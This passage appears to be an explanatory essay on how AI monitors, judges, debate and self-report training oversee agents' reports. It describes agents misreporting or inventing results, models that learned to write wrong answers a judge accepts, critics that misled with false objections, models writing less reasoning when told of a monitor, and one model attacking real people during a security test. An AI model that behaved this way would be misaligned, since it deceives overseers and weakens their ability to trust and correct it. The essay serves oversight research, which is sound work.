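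Averaging the scores of different models helped more than asking the same model several times, because repeated answers share the same bias. The averaged scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85. Models from one company often made similar errors, so the best combinations used models from several companies.

Severity scores can also be used to choose which transcripts to review more closely. Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.04 per transcript and Opus 4.8 cost $0.42. Scoring 10,000 transcripts with Gemini 3 Flash and rescoring the most severe tenth with Opus 4.8 would cost about $820, compared with $4,200 for scoring them all with Opus 4.8.

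The reference scores came from a more elaborate set of models that were given the details of the inserted failure. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases, but a judge could still score well by sharing the reference models' biases. The five failure types also didn't include misleading reports. The severity of a misleading report depends on what the reader will do with it, which the transcript may not show. Reporting 15 passes instead of 14 might not matter to a manager, or it might decide whether the release goes ahead.

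### Why oversight depends on accurate reports

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that is too large or too hard for people to check directly. Much of it relies on other models. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. People often see little beyond what these monitors flag and what the agents report.

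An alteration that passes the first check can affect several later decisions. Suppose the company's 10,000 daily claims come in 500 reports of 20 claims each, and a coordinating agent summarizes ten reports at a time for a manager. The checker missed 46 altered claims. If these are spread at random, about 60% of the 50 summaries will draw on at least one report that contains an altered claim. Some summaries will leave the altered claim out, but when a summary includes it, comparing the summary with the reports won't reveal the alteration, because the reports contain it too.

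The same problem affects the supervision of agents. A supervisor who reads that an agent ran a safety test may allow the agent to do more on its own. If the report is wrong, the supervisor can make a bad decision about the agent as well as about the task.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

Checking a claim against a record is often much easier than producing the result it describes. A monitor can confirm that 14 of 16 endpoints passed by finding the test output and comparing two numbers, without being able to write the tests or fix the failures. A weaker or cheaper model might therefore be able to supervise a stronger one. This advantage shrinks when the problem is something the text leaves out, when the check requires expert judgment, or when the record doesn't contain the evidence.

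For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some passages and deleting others. An early version of the test was too easy, and making it harder required deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, and the worst of the 11 systems listed found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be unreported ones.

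The systems saw only the edited papers, while a monitor of agents' reports can also read the source. Having the source should help, but Litvak notes that models also did badly in an earlier test that gave them both versions and asked what was missing.

Finding 93 errors also took a lot of reading, because the 11 systems wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. Nobody checked how many of the comments were correct, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

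Reviews of real papers suggest that models are better at finding problems than at deciding which ones matter. In a survey with 5,834 responses about reviews for a large AI conference, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but the AI had trouble judging which issues were most significant (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters but that the human ones made points that could come only from years of experience. A monitor needs some of this judgment to recognize that a hold from security matters more than most other messages an agent read.

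Checking an agent's claim is no easier than redoing the work when the transcript contains no evidence to check it against. If an agent says that it inspected a chart and found nothing unusual, for example, the transcript may show only that it opened the file. The monitor would have to inspect the chart itself.

### Critiques and debate

A model can help a person or a weaker model reach a verdict instead of giving one itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review earlier work on this idea in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In studies from 2022 and 2024, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models also invented some problems. In debate, proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one.

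In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, but *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found smaller gains or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Overseeing an agent is more like the first case, because few people will read a 500,000-token transcript. A debater could quote Priya's request to hold the release, and a human judge would only have to read that message.

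Hearing only one side can make a judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, even when it argued for the wrong answer, so their accuracy fell. An agent's report on its own work is also one-sided.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The study had 507 participants across all conditions.

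| Who judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after one adviser argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people who read a debate is probably real (p = .028). But only 53 of their 92 answers after the debate were correct (58%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%), and guessing would give 50%. Debate corrected many wrong beliefs without making people reliable judges. In a larger pool that included participants from the group experiments, 61% of the answers after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A review team could use confidence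 to decide which cases need a second person.

Elasky and colleagues used coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points and lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. The critic made no clear difference to macro-F1 in the other two pairings.

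The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often when it had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a team can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

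Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. For agents' reports, this suggests giving the reviewer each flagged claim with one objection and the passage it rests on, though no study here tested that.

A shared critique could also make reviewers less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a research paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The new ratings may be closer together because all four people anchored on the critique, but one paper and four people are too few to establish that.

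Debate may also become less effective as models improve. Elasky and colleagues report that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but that success rates fell in all four as the supervised model got stronger.

### Training agents to report their own faults

Agents can also be trained to admit what they did wrong. In one recent experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it had just made, then gave it a task with a secret objective and questioned it afterward to test whether it would admit to that too. In another experiment, training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings not used in training. This kind of training worked only if it included situations where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

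At an honesty rate of 52%, nearly half of the answers are dishonest, so self-reports can't replace a monitor. Self-reports also depend on the agent having some information about the fault. An agent that falsely claimed to have re-run two tests could see that its transcript contains no such call and admit it. But an agent that misread 14 as 15 might repeat the wrong number when asked, without intending to deceive. An admission is most useful as a reason to check a report, and the lack of one is weak evidence that the report is accurate.

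### Training on a monitor's verdicts

A company that runs a monitor may want to train its agents to avoid flags. The agents can then learn to write accurate reports, or merely reports that the monitor accepts. Suppose a monitor flags the claim "I re-ran the two failing endpoints and both now pass." Actually running the tests would remove the flag, but a vaguer sentence, such as "The endpoint failures have been addressed," might also remove it. Training against a monitor that tests only for entailment wouldn't discourage an agent from dropping Priya's condition.

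In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of learning on mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model with rewards from a weaker Gemini judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. A program checked the final answers against the correct ones, but the researchers used the results only to measure progress.

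At first, the model learned to solve more problems, and its accuracy rose from slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% to a peak of 72.6%. With more training, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge hadn't changed, but its verdicts became less and less reliable on the solutions it received.

In a second version, the model also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't then decline as it had in the first version. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first version and that result. The two versions differ little in peak accuracy, but avoiding the later decline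 matters more, because a team without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by another group in which the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections.

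These experiments used mathematics, so they don't show how quickly an agent would learn to write misleading reports. But they show that a monitor's measured accuracy can stop being valid once its verdicts affect training. Elasky and colleagues also point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable. A team that trains on verdicts would need to retest the monitor on the trained agent's reports, using labels not used in training.

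### Models that suspect a test

Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than expected.

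In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. The article also mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

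A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity to try to measure whether it did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the suspicion was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But a judge model assigned those scores, and cheema argues that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

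If agents report more carefully when they suspect a test, tests underestimate how often they misreport in real use. Suppose agents alter 0.5% of claims in tests but 2% at work. A monitor that misses 22.8% of alterations would let through about 46 altered claims in every 10,000, while the team would expect about 11. The catch rate could change too, because agents might word their misreports differently when they don't suspect a test. Planting errors avoids part of this problem because the experimenters choose the errors. However, the monitor is usually a language model too, and it might read more carefully if the task looks like a test.

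Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. By the same reasoning, an agent that invents a result in a test because it believes nobody will use the result could also invent one in real work.

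Testing monitors where they are used would narrow the gap. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether monitors cover all internal uses of agents and would detect an agent that escaped control. To test how well monitors catch misleading reports, evaluators could have people compare a random sample of real reports, including ones the monitor had passed, with the transcripts. At an error rate of 2% and GauntletScore's catch rate, only about one in 177 passed claims would be altered, so people would have to check thousands of passed claims to estimate the miss rate with any precision.
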